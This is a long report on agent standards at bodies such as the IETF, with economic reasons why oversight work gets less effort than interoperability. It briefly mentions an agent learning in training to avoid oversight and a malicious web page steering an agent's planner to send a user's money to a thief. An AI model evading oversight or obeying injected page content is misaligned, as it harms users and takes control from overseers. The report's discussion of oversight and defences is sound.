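Companies that send many people to a committee tend to do well there, for at least three possible reasons. They may have enough power that others give way even to a weak proposal. They may have the expertise to write better proposals. Or they may have more at stake and so put in more effort, which would explain both their numbers and their success. For example, a router manufacturer has more to gain from a routing standard than a hospital does, even though both depend on the internet.

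Hiding names at the IETF showed that success depended on more than a draft's content, since the content was the same whether or not the email listed its authors. However, readers may have had good reason to trust those authors. Simcoe and Waguespack tested this by counting later citations. If well-known authors could get published more easily, some of their weaker drafts should have got through, and their RFCs should have fewer citations on average. Later RFCs cited the chairs' work more often than other authors' work, and patents cited both about equally. Academic articles may have cited the chairs' work less often, but that result was inconclusive. The researchers tentatively concluded that the names were a useful guide to quality.

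This test is weakened by the fact that people who write RFCs may also favour colleagues they know. The citations from patents are less open to this bias, but they are also less precise. An average can also hide favouritism, because a few exceptional RFCs by chairs could offset several weak ones that were approved because of their authors' reputation.

Expertise is also hard to separate from an employer's money. Baron and Kanevskaia attribute most of the top companies' advantage in winning chair posts to individual experience, but they acknowledge that an employer may have paid for it. If a company sends an engineer to every meeting for ten years and she becomes a chair, a statistical model will attribute her post to her attendance record rather than to the company. She is still an expert, and may disagree with her employer or take her skills to another one.

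The role of stakes is the least well tested. Baron and Kanevskaia expected only a handful of companies to compete for chair posts, because companies with moderate interests can leave the work to larger ones with similar interests. The appointments at the IETF fit this to some extent, since employees of the other top-20 organizations did worse than those of the top five. But the researchers did not measure how much money each company stood to gain from a particular standard.

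The best-supported explanation is therefore that companies pay for experience, which builds both skill and reputation, and that reputation gets proposals read. Outright pressure does occur, as the steel companies showed, but the statistical studies provide little evidence that large companies usually succeed this way.

### When large companies block each other

Large companies also hinder each other. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, as the internet was becoming commercial. He measured commercial interest by the share of company email domains on a working group's mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

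Groups with more companies might also have harder technical problems, so Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same procedure, often in the same groups, but companies have little reason to fight over them because nobody has to follow them. For each additional percentage point of company participation, standards took 7.8 days longer relative to these documents. Company participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which corresponds to nearly eight months. The average standard took just over two years.

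Simcoe's other estimates ranged from about 5 to 12 days per point. The highest estimate accounts for controversial drafts being moved off the standards track to avoid a fight. Delays were longest in the upper layers of internet technology, where new applications were appearing and companies had products to protect. For example, Microsoft and AOL submitted competing proposals to a working group on instant messaging. Agent protocols are also in these upper layers, so they may be prone to similar disputes.

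A simplified version of Simcoe's model shows why rivals may hold out even when both want a standard. Suppose a standard is worth 10 to each of two companies, and the one whose design is chosen gains another 6. If they wait another year, each has an even chance of winning. Waiting is then worth 13 on average, minus 1 for the cost of the delay. The company that is about to lose will agree now only if

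10 + *γ* × *b* ≥ 12

where *b* is what the winner gives up as a concession and *γ* is the fraction of it that benefits the loser. If the whole concession reaches the loser (*γ* = 1), the winner can give up 2 and keep 14, and both do at least as well as they would by waiting. If only a quarter reaches the loser, perhaps because the compromise makes the technology clumsy, the winner has to give up 8 and keeps only 8. The winner would rather wait too, and the dispute goes on.

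Companies are therefore most likely to block one another when there are only a few of them, they are similar in strength, and each has a product to protect and little to offer the others. If one company is much stronger than the rest, it will probably win quickly. If there are many rivals, each has only a small chance of winning and less reason to hold out. Holding out can improve the result, since the companies may develop better designs in the meantime, but in Simcoe's model they wait longer than is good for the group.

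Academic and nonprofit authors faced an additional delay of about five months. Simcoe attributes this to their having less to trade, because they usually work on only one or two standards. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another. When he compares documents within the same working group, the estimated delay falls to about three months and is no longer statistically significant.

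Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, considered ways to end such contests sooner. In their model, waiting has some value because companies know how good their own proposals are, and those with better ones hold out longer. Immediately choosing a proposal at random could be better or worse than waiting. Letting a neutral person break a deadlock can improve on both, even if that person doesn't know which proposal is best. MCP's lead maintainers can also break deadlocks, but they work for Anthropic, which has its own products to protect.

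## How much standards work on agents concerns safety and oversight?

Only a small part of the standards work on agents deals with limiting, stopping or auditing them, and most of the documents that do so only give advice. Work on identity, authorization and security is further along. The claim that standards writers neglect safety is therefore fairly convincing if safety means human oversight, but much weaker if it includes security. There seems to be no count across all the standards bodies. The evidence comes from a study of two protocols, the charters of IETF working groups and the documents themselves.

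### What counts as safety work

How much standards work on agents concerns safety and oversight depends heavily on how those terms are defined, as five efforts at the IETF in mid-2026 show. DAWN was about discovery, agentproto about communication and DMSC about collaboration across networks. AUDIT was a proposal for tracing what agents had done. WIMSE, an existing working group on identifying software as it runs, was considering a draft on agents.

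Only one of the five, AUDIT, was mainly about oversight. If identity and authorization also count, the WIMSE draft makes it two. If any security component is enough, all five qualify, because DAWN's charter includes protecting its data from tampering, agentproto's proposed charter covers authentication, and DMSC has "secured" in its name.

There is a good argument for a broad definition of safety and oversight. If a hotel can't tell which agent made a booking, nobody can revoke that agent's access or hold its owner responsible. But *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a credential showing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. A traveller's agent with valid credentials could still overspend.

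Interoperability work can also help with oversight. For example, the agentproto presenters' session protocol would help a traveller stop part of a task that several agents share. Classifying each working group as either safety or interoperability misses this overlap.

### Trust and security in A2A and ERC-8004

The most relevant figures come from *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which compares the public discussions of A2A and ERC-8004. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for identifying agents on the Ethereum blockchain, and it aims to let agents from different organizations deal with each other without existing trust. Anyone may use it or join its discussions, and it advances by rough consensus, while eight companies decide on A2A.

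Wang and Zhang collected 6,030 forum posts, comments and code submissions in March 2026, then removed very short records and those from bots. This left 4,323 records, of which 4,181 were from A2A and 142 from ERC-8004. A language model wrote a short label for each record and used a sample of 300 labels to draw up 19 themes. It then assigned each record to the theme that fitted best. The two discussions differed most on these themes:

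| Theme | Share of A2A records | Share of ERC-8004 records |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and security | 4.0% | 34.5% |
| Documentation and examples | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Protocol specification | 7.9% | 13.4% |
| Software development kits | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Tooling and automation | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Transport mechanisms | 3.2% | 0.0% |

A2A still had more records on trust and security in absolute terms, about 167 compared with 49.

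Participation was similarly unequal in the two projects. Wang and Zhang linked people who had posted in the same thread and calculated how unevenly these links were distributed. The Gini coefficient was 0.779 for A2A and 0.804 for ERC-8004, so open entry did not make participation more even. The three best-connected people accounted for 15% of interactions in A2A and 32% in ERC-8004. In A2A, two of the three worked for Google and one for Microsoft.

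These figures are some evidence against the simple theory that a few dominant participants crowd out safety, since two discussions dominated to the same degree had very different subjects. But two protocols are too few to refute the theory.

Wang and Zhang attribute the difference in discussion topics to governance, and argue that communities that discuss accountability will build systems for accountability. But the two protocols also have different purposes. ERC-8004 exists to establish trust between strangers, so its supporters naturally discuss trust. A2A is a large software project, with thousands of comments on code and documentation. Suppose 50 of the 150 posts in a discussion, or a third, are about trust. If the same people then build the software and write another 1,000 posts about bugs and examples, the share about trust falls to about 4%, even though their interest in trust hasn't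 declined.

The theme is also a weak measure of work on human oversight. It covers reputation schemes, trust scores and credential checks, which mostly concern identity and security, so a high share would not show that people had discussed when an agent must stop.

The ERC-8004 sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the 142 records were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the trust and security share would be roughly 27% to 43%. The true uncertainty is larger because most records come from one forum thread, where a long argument can produce dozens of posts.

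Labelling errors are harder to assess. When Wang and Zhang had three other language models classify the type of argument in each record, all three agreed on only about two thirds of the records. They report no such test for the theme labels, which produced the 4.0% and 34.5%. They also repeated the analysis with 33 more blockchain standards and a different model, which generated its own list of 12 themes. The largest theme was compliance for the blockchain standards and documentation for A2A, each with about 31% of records. The general contrast therefore remained, but the overall difference in subjects was less than half as large as in the first analysis.

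The study could not include the meetings of A2A's steering committee, Google's internal design reviews or negotiations between partners. Companies may prefer to discuss security flaws in private because public discussion could help attackers. The 4.0% is therefore a share of A2A's public discussion only.

### What the charters leave out

Excluding a topic from a charter can matter more than giving it a small share of the discussion. The IETF's October charter for DAWN excludes identity management for agents during the group's "initial phase". It also excludes ways to evaluate trust, beyond the secure exchange of information. A later charter, for DAWN or another group, may cover both.

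DAWN could help the traveller's agent find the agents of a hotel chain she already uses and make sure that nobody has altered the entries in transit, but it would not show whether a hotel's agent was honest.

Several people at the July session wanted the group's scope to include trust. According to IETF minutes, Usama Sardar said that excluding it made little sense because some agents on the wider internet might be malicious. Another participant argued that the group logically had to define trust before discovery. Éric Vyncke, the responsible director, insisted that the group needed a narrow scope to succeed. The final charter partly addresses Sardar's concern by leaving out searches of the wider internet.

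The IETF's review strengthened one security commitment in DAWN's charter. The August draft said only that the group would "consider" confidentiality (protection against eavesdropping) and integrity (protection against tampering). According to the IETF's ballot record, steering group member Roman Danyliw blocked the draft and asked whether DAWN could then ignore them. The approved charter says DAWN's work will provide integrity, but it makes no equally firm commitment to confidentiality.

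The proposed agentproto charter, which Krishnan and the other proponents presented in slides, excludes "AI agent behavioral security" and the standardization of how agents make decisions. It gives preventing a model from making things up as an example of what is excluded. It still allows a protocol to ask the user to confirm an action, and it mentions revoking an agent's access separately from the user's and auditing the agent's actions. These parts could still change, since participants rejected the initial scope in July.

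Altanai Bisht objected to the exclusion of behavioural security. Bisht wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls, but did not expect it to solve deepfakes. According to the IETF's minutes, Suresh Krishnan said later in the session that decisions about what an agent is authorized to do belonged in the OAuth group. That covers permissions but not the audit signals Bisht wanted.

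The charter excludes user interfaces, which also limits what confirmation can achieve. Two applications could send the same request to confirm a payment, but one might show the traveller the full price and the other only a small "allow" button. The protocol would work equally well with both, and would not reduce consent fatigue.

The charter of MCP's working group on agents similarly excludes how an agent plans, remembers and chooses models, according to the Model Context Protocol website. Engineers have a reason for such limits, because a protocol can check a message's format but not whether the program that sent it made a good decision.

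### Do the other groups do the work?

Charles Eckel, the IETF director responsible for agentproto, welcomed DAWN's exclusions because they left identity and authorization to other groups. In August he noted that WIMSE was adopting a draft on both subjects, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). By 9 September the draft was an official WIMSE working document, so another group had taken up the identity work that DAWN excluded.

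However, the July version of the draft proposes best practices rather than a new protocol. It explains how to apply existing standards, including OAuth 2.0, to agents. Its six authors work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, several of which sell identity or security products.

Reviewers also raised safety issues. *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)* (Bu, 2026), from a June email thread, recommended separating the part of an agent that plans from the part that uses its credentials. If a malicious web page confuses the planner, the part that uses the credentials can still enforce a narrower policy. The traveller's agent might then decide to send her money to a thief but lack permission to do so.

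Authorization is less complete. In April, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and other documents on agent identity. They rated only WIMSE's existing approach, together with a related open standard called SPIFFE, as ready for production, and only for identifying software. They gave partial marks to OAuth, MCP, A2A and the draft that WIMSE later adopted. They found that OAuth works well when one person authorizes one agent, but not when that agent passes the task to a second agent, which passes it to a third. At the agentproto session, Kathleen Moriarty said that OAuth had been found not to fit, and mentioned alternative proposals.

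The OAuth group has drafts on passing authority between organizations. But *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft addressed to WIMSE, was still setting out the problem and the requirements in August.

| Subject | Left out by | Where it might go | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of agents | DAWN, agentproto | WIMSE | Best-practice draft adopted |
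| What an agent may do | agentproto | OAuth | Usable for simple cases; chains of agents unresolved |
| Whether to trust an agent | DAWN | A possible later charter | No group named |
| How an agent behaves | agentproto | No group named | Participants discussed audit signals |

It is also unclear which group is handling the question of who is responsible for an agent. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out at the agentproto session that an audit is useful only if someone can still identify who was responsible after sessions end and credentials expire. He asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership of an agent as a gap or assume that someone else was handling it. The draft minutes record no answer. Thomas Hardjono had asked a related question about legal liability, and said that the American Bar Association was interested.

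Other groups have therefore taken on much of the identity work and part of the authorization work. Their standards also need users. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared keys, which make it hard to tell afterwards which agent acted.

### The AUDIT proposal

The most direct attempt to start an IETF group on oversight came in May 2026. Mirja Kühlewind of the equipment maker Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, proposed a working group called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. They and Pam Dingle of Microsoft requested a session (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). The proposed chair was Yaroslav Rosomakho of Zscaler, who also helped write the WIMSE draft.

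*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. Her agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. She wants a refund but cannot find out which of the three agents made the mistake.

In their design, the traveller's application records what she asked for and approved. Each agent records its actions and the tasks it hands to others, and the airline's system records what it did. Every request carries a shared identifier, so an auditor can later put the records in order. If her agent asked for the cheapest ticket and the agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the fault probably lies with the agency.

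A dishonest company could write a false record, so the design allows two optional checks. Attestation ties a record to a cryptographic identity and can provide evidence about the system that produced it. A transparency log, kept by another party, makes it hard to deny later that the record existed. The design also lets a company store its own agents' records, which, according to the draft, requires more trust in that company.

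AUDIT would have covered only part of oversight. Its proposed charter, which Birkholz (2026) sent to a related mailing list in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, planned standards for the format of audit records and for sending audit information between systems. The records would help explain a bad booking afterwards, but using them to stop an agent during a task was outside the scope. The charter also ruled out "auditing policies or compliance frameworks", so the group would not have decided what companies must record or how long they must keep it.

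The proposal attracted some interest but no large coalition. Its request listed three supporters from three organizations and an expected 100 people, compared with nine supporters and 200 people for agentproto. Thomas Fossati of Linaro saw considerable overlap with four existing groups, which he called both good and bad. In the same discussion, Brooks (2026) asked how agents would prove their identity, and Kühlewind answered that AUDIT would rely on other groups for this. Sweeney (2026) also asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth.

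The organizers had little time to build support. Birkholz circulated the charter on 20 May, and the organizers wanted comments by that Friday so they could decide whether to request a session. Kühlewind filed the request on 22 May and revised it twice within a week. The IETF declined it on 6 July. The request's history page, IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), gives no reason for the decision.

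Overlap may have counted against AUDIT, but the IETF approved a session for agentproto, which also overlapped with the identity and authorization groups. The IETF had also declined to consider a working group for DMSC, so its refusal of AUDIT does not show that it is hostile to safety work. Because of that refusal, none of the three July sessions on agents was devoted to tracing what agents had done.

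Kühlewind and Birkholz have continued without a working group and published a revised draft on 7 September. Some of their ideas could also enter standards work through agentproto, whose proposed charter mentions evidence requirements for agents' actions.

At least two people have written competing proposals on their own. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a common logging format. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) covers records for regulators, and a companion draft covers when an agent should refer a decision to a person. Both proposals were meant to become standards, but the March and May versions had no official standing and have passed their expiry dates. Newer versions may exist. The three documents are evidence of individual effort rather than organized work.

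### What existing documents require

Outside the IETF, the most direct counterexample to the claim of neglect is the draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It covers how people control and monitor AI systems of all kinds, and builds on an earlier ISO/IEC specification about whether people can control automated AI systems. National bodies began voting on it in November 2025, and the German public consultation ran until 16 February 2026. But the document only offers guidance, so an organization could read it and decide that its agent needs no human approval for purchases under 900 euros without breaking any requirement.

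The European drafts go further. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* would include both requirements and guidance on human oversight. A company that claims to follow the finished standard would have to meet those requirements, and the standard's link to the AI Act gives it more legal weight than most of the other documents.

Security groups outside the formal standards bodies also work on agent security. OWASP, a nonprofit community of software security specialists, has published a list of the ten most serious security risks of agents, with advice on reducing each one. Otsuka and colleagues found the list sound in concept, but it does not define a protocol or controls that a developer could implement directly.

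The table lists the main documents and shows why the definition of safety matters so much.

| Document | Subject | Requires or advises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety and oversight** | | | |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human control and monitoring | Advises | Draft; ballot began November 2025 |
| European trustworthiness draft | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Requires, for companies that claim to follow it | Draft |
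| Guidance from NIST and two US security agencies | Preventing, stopping and reporting incidents | Advises | Published October 2026 |
| AUDIT architecture | Tracing agents' actions | Advises | Individual draft |
| MCP's consent rules | Users' consent to data access and operations | Requires consent, but leaves applications to obtain it | In use |
| **Security and identity** | | | |
| OAuth 2.0 | Delegated access | Requires, for systems that implement it | In use |
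| WIMSE's agent draft | Identity and authorization | Advises | Adopted by the group |
| DAWN's protocol | Protecting discovery information from tampering | Will require, for systems that implement it | Planned |
| OWASP's list of risks | Attacks on agents | Advises | Published |
| European cybersecurity draft | Attacks on AI systems | Requires, for companies that claim to follow it | Draft |

Requirements on human oversight are scarce, and the most detailed are probably in a European draft that was not written specifically for agents. Neither the AI Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a formal category, a choice that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes as deliberate. The risk management draft still requires companies to consider a system's autonomy.

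It is uncertain whether this will be enough for agents. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, predicted that the European standards would probably not fully address the risks. Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the drafts, but warn that an agent could learn during training to avoid oversight. They also argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways its maker cannot trace.

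They had some inside knowledge, since one of them, Enrico Panai, is a convenor for the European work on human oversight. But confidentiality rules kept them from quoting most of the drafts, so they reasoned from the law to what a standard would have to contain. Their account is better evidence of what the standards should cover than of what the committee has agreed. For example, a company that sells a recruitment agent needs to know whether a person must check every rejected applicant or only a sample, and the law's wording is too general to settle that.

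## Why does safety work attract less organized effort?

Companies profit from their own interoperability work, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to users and bystanders who aren't represented on standards committees. This is probably the main reason companies organize more to connect agents than to stop them, although no one seems to have tested this directly for agent standards. Industries have organized for safety when accidents cost them money or when customers insisted on proof of safety.

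### Who pays for a year of committee work?

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. His later summary, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organization that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide whether it passes. A farmer who considers only his own income therefore doesn't pay, and if every farmer does the same, nobody lobbies for the tariff.

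One member of a group will pay for the whole job alone if

*F* × *V* > *C*

where *V* is the gain to the group, *F* is the fraction of it that goes to this member, and *C* is the cost. A very large gain can therefore fail to attract any effort if it is spread over enough people.

As an invented example, suppose that two engineers' committee work costs $500,000 a year, including travel. Five platform companies would gain $10 million a year from a standard for connecting agents, or $2 million each. Twenty million users would gain $40 million a year from a standard way to stop an agent partway through a task, or $2 each. The platforms would gain nothing from the stop mechanism.

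Any of the five platforms would pay for the connection work, even if the other four contributed nothing. No user would pay for work on the stop mechanism, although it is worth four times as much in total. If the cost were split equally, each user would owe 2.5 cents, but someone would have to collect the money from 20 million people who would get the mechanism whether or not they paid.

If the law made platforms compensate users for the losses that a stop mechanism would have prevented, each platform with a fifth of the users would gain $8 million a year from the mechanism. Any one of them would then pay for the work, and would do so even if it had to bear only a little more than a sixteenth of its users' losses.

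Customers can have the same effect. If business customers brought each platform $1 million in yearly profit and refused to buy agents that lack a standard stop mechanism, each platform would again pay for the work on its own.

| Who gains, and from what | Number | Total gain per year | Gain for each | Would one pay $500,000 alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms, from the connection standard | 5 | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
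| Users, from the stop mechanism | 20 million | $40 million | $2 | No |
| Platforms, from the stop mechanism | 5 | $0 | $0 | No |
| The same, if platforms are liable for users' losses | 5 | $40 million | $8 million | Yes |
| The same, if business customers insist on it | 5 | $5 million | $1 million | Yes |

This works only if customers want the same mechanism in different companies' agents. If any stop button would satisfy them, a platform could build its own and advertise it as an advantage over its rivals.

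Small groups also find it easier to share costs. Suppose a second team of engineers would cost another $500,000 and add $1.5 million to the five platforms' total gain, or $300,000 each. No platform would pay for the team alone, but all five would be better off if they paid $100,000 each. They have a reason to bargain because each notices when another drops out, whereas nobody notices when one user in 20 million does.

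A group with one very large member can also get the work done. If a travel company gained $2 million a year from the stop mechanism, it would pay the $500,000 itself and everyone else would benefit for free. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

Large groups of small members need selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Professional associations, for example, offer their members journals, insurance and referrals. A board seat at the AAIF is a similar incentive, since a company that doesn't pay can use MCP but has no vote on the foundation's budget. A consumer organization has less to offer its members, because a safety feature such as a stop button works for non-members too. Olson noted that no major country had most of its consumers in an organization that worked mainly for them.

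Olson's argument gives a reason to expect less safety work than people would want, but it is less good at explaining the work that does get done. Kühlewind and Birkholz, for example, kept revising their AUDIT design for tracing agents, and unions and nonprofits follow the European committee. Public money pays for some of this, but some people also work on oversight because they think it is important or because it is their profession.

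### Connecting agents and protecting other people

Connection standards also have the advantage that each adopter gains as others join. Suppose adopting a standard costs a company 6 and brings it 2 for every other company that uses it. With three other adopters the company breaks even, and with ten it gains 14. The hard part is getting the first few companies to adopt the standard.

Suppose a stop mechanism also costs a company 6, but saves the company only 1 and saves other people 20. Adopting it would make everyone together better off by 15, but the company would lose 5 no matter how many rivals had adopted it. If all the companies agreed at a conference to start on the same day, they could launch the connection standard, but this would not help with the stop mechanism because each company would still lose 5 by adopting it.

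Computer security has similar problems. Anderson and Moore's 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, argues that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design. In one of their examples, a person might pay $20 for antivirus software to stop a virus from wiping her own hard disk, but not to stop it from using her computer to attack Microsoft's website.

Some security protocols, such as SSH and IPsec, which protect connections between computers, spread anyway because they were useful to the first company that installed them. More secure versions of the internet's naming and routing systems needed many organizations to adopt them and had trouble getting started. A stop mechanism could spread the way SSH did, because a company that runs a thousand agents wants to be able to halt them, though it has less reason to let a customer or a hotel halt them.

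Liability can change how carefully a company works as well as how much it spends. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card payment unless they could show the customer had cheated. British banks could usually avoid liability by saying that their cash machines were secure and the customer must be wrong. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The comparison covers only two countries, but it suggests that budgets can be a poor measure of safety.

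Protection also depends on how different people's efforts combine. If each family in a medieval city guards one stretch of the wall, the city is only as safe as its least guarded stretch. Tracing actions through a chain of agents is often similar, because one agent without records leaves a gap. Longer chains make a gap more likely, and a company that expects one elsewhere has less reason to keep good records itself.

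Anderson and Moore also argue that companies building a platform commonly ignore security at first, because they need other developers to make products for it and security can make this harder. Once they dominate the market, they add too much security to lock customers in. MCP fits the first part of this pattern to some extent. According to Bucknall and colleagues, its official registry of servers left source-code scanning and protection against malicious tools to later versions. But the project added optional access control early on.

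Even a company that wants to sell a safer agent may find that buyers won't pay more for it. A traveller can compare agents by price and speed, but she can't easily test whether a stop button works halfway through a booking. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem with used cars. If half the cars in a town are worth $2,000 and half $1,000, and buyers can't tell which is which, nobody will pay $2,000. The owners of good cars then withdraw them, and the price falls towards $1,000. A standard with independent testing could help buyers identify safer agents, so companies that already have good safeguards may have a reason to support such a standard.

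### When industry organized for safety

Some industries have had such testing for a long time. Factory Mutual, an American insurance system founded in 1835, built up a staff of hundreds of engineers and technicians, with inspectors to check that industrial policyholders followed its standards. It paid for their fires, so it gained by preventing them. More recently, banking standards for shop card terminals specified how much it should cost an attacker to break into one.

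Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in 1894, to test their products for safety and let them use its label. Local building codes, large retailers and liability insurers often require the label, so manufacturers need it to sell their products. The label is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, since only companies that pay and pass the test can use it.

*Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit 1990) is the most detailed study of such standards. By then UL had more than 500 standards, and its inspectors visited each producer at least four times a year. UL's own engineers wrote the standards, so one unhappy manufacturer could not block them. But UL needed the support of the industry as a whole, and its engineers talked about "what they can get away with". UL also never seriously considered whether a product was too dangerous to sell, since a ban would have ended the income from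 testing it. It declined to write a standard for aircraft fire extinguishers because the market was too small to cover the cost.

Cheit compared four pairs of American safety standards, each made up of one standard from a government agency and one from a private body on the same subject. He judged a standard reasonable if there was credible evidence that its benefits were more than trivial and that its costs did not clearly exceed them.

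| Subject | Government standard | Private standard |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions and fires in grain elevators | Reasonable | Too lax |
| Woodstoves | Too strict | Reasonable |
| Gas space heaters | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Fires on aircraft | Too strict | Too strict |

Only one of the four private standards was too lax, a better record than one might expect from industry committees. However, these are one researcher's judgements, and he lacked the data to compare costs and benefits fully. He also chose subjects on which both sides had already written standards, so the study provides little evidence about hazards that industry left alone, which are the main worry about agents.

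Consumer groups had little influence on the private standards, but other people on the committees had reasons to care about safety. Insurers pushed UL to tighten its requirements for metal chimneys. Gas utilities asked for safer appliances because their employees had to deal with the victims of accidents. Firefighters and the pilots' union took part in National Fire Protection Association committees. One airline's representative was a safety engineer who sometimes took positions that his superiors opposed.

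Makers of dust-control equipment also argued for cleaner grain elevators. Similarly, the security companies behind the WIMSE draft would probably gain customers from a standard that requires products like theirs. This may be one reason security work is further along than work on human oversight, where companies have fewer products to sell.

Cheit found little outside demand for the lax standard on grain elevators. The association's staff contact could not name any organization that used it, and the grain industry opposed rules on clearing up dust, the most serious hazard. A series of explosions in 1977 did not significantly change this. Demand for the private standard for aircraft was also weak, but that standard was too strict, which Cheit attributes to the unusual fear of flying. Outside demand therefore does not fully explain how strict a standard is.

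Avoiding government regulation, another common explanation for why industries write safety standards, was the dominant motive only for gas heaters. Most of UL's standards covered products that no federal agency was about to regulate.

Even industries with reasonable safety standards neglected work whose benefits they would have had to share. The American Gas Association had a national system for reporting accidents, but a staff member said only one report reached a standards committee in 1985. Manufacturers kept their injury records private, partly because injured customers could use them in court. UL did not study a device that might have reduced dangerous deposits from woodstoves, because nobody in the industry would pay for the research. Government laboratories did much more of this work. Sharing records of incidents with AI agents is likely to have the same problem, since every developer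 could learn from them but the company that shares them risks a lawsuit.

### Insurance for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in San Francisco is trying to apply the insurers' approach to agents. It certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and insures them. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often require particular precautions. According to LRQA, which sells assessments and has partnered with AIUC, certified companies must test their agents with thousands of simulated attacks every quarter.

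Early users of the standard include UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs, which obtained insurance for its voice agents by getting certified. In InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, co-founder Mati Staniszewski presents the certificate as a way to help business customers use ElevenLabs' agents on a large scale. Demand from business customers therefore seems to matter here, as in the invented example, but these customers mainly want to avoid their own losses. People who talk to a voice agent benefit only to the extent that harming them would cost the business using it money.

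Most insurers do not yet reward safer agents in this way. A July 2026 AIUC report, written partly by researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that insurers have not priced most of these risks, so a company that adds a stop mechanism is unlikely to get a lower premium. AIUC sells an alternative to silent cover, and some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance.

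Some insurers have started to offer explicit AI cover. Since January 2026, an industry-standard form has let insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. If victims can sue successfully, a company without cover has to pay for the harm itself, which gives it more reason to prevent accidents.

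Agents may also be harder to insure than factories. Anderson and Moore explain that one flaw in widely used software can affect many policyholders at once, so insurers have to charge more or avoid the risk. A fire in one factory rarely causes fires in others, but a flaw in MCP or a popular model could affect thousands of companies on the same day.

### Other explanations

Companies might also do little safety work in standards bodies because nobody yet knows what to standardize. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that many security problems with agents have no robust technical solution. Developers also update the underlying models often, so the weaknesses a protocol must address can change within months. In Europe, important research on attacks against agents came too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard, according to Nannini and colleagues.

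Immaturity is a good explanation for the lack of standards on how agents make decisions. It is less convincing for records of what agents did, since the AUDIT proposal relied mostly on familiar tools such as shared identifiers and logs. Companies also standardized connections between agents despite this immaturity, and revised the protocols every few months. UL certified woodstoves for decades without any estimates of injuries, relying on its engineers' judgement.

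Another explanation is that safety belongs in a different layer of the technology, such as the applications, which MCP relies on to handle consent. An application controls what the traveller sees before she approves a payment, but it cannot stop a whole task by itself. If her agent has passed the hotel booking to an agency's agent, both agents and the hotel's system have to respond to the same stop signal.

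Each company can also easily assume that another is responsible, since one may make the model, another build the agent and a third run it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the "many hands" problem. It argues that the EU's AI Act does not deal with the problem adequately, because the Act relies on companies passing information to each other.

Companies and regulators may also do safety work outside standards bodies. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models contains extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, and AIUC-1 did not come from a formal standards body. Counting only the work of bodies such as the IETF therefore understates the total effort. But the EU code is for model makers, and a company's private safety methods do not enable its agents to obey another company's stop signal.

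Finally, companies may avoid firm safety standards because they fear lawsuits. Cheit found signs of this in several private standards. Committees wrote vague provisions, put some of their advice in appendices and avoided addressing how customers might misuse a product. The committee on gas heaters resisted requiring a sensor that detects low oxygen. Members privately worried that manufacturers would be blamed whenever the sensor failed, even if it prevented many deaths. The committee added the requirement only after the government had done so.

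Fear of lawsuits could make committees especially reluctant to require human oversight. The committees in Cheit's study were more willing to set requirements for equipment than for employees' behaviour, because a company can't guarantee that its employees will follow a rule every time. Requiring a person to review an agent's decisions is a rule about employees' behaviour. This could explain why most documents on overseeing agents only give advice, but the immaturity of the science could also explain it.

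The table lists evidence that would help to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Supporting evidence would be that |
|---|---|
| The benefits go to other people | Companies do more safety work once they become liable or large customers insist on it |
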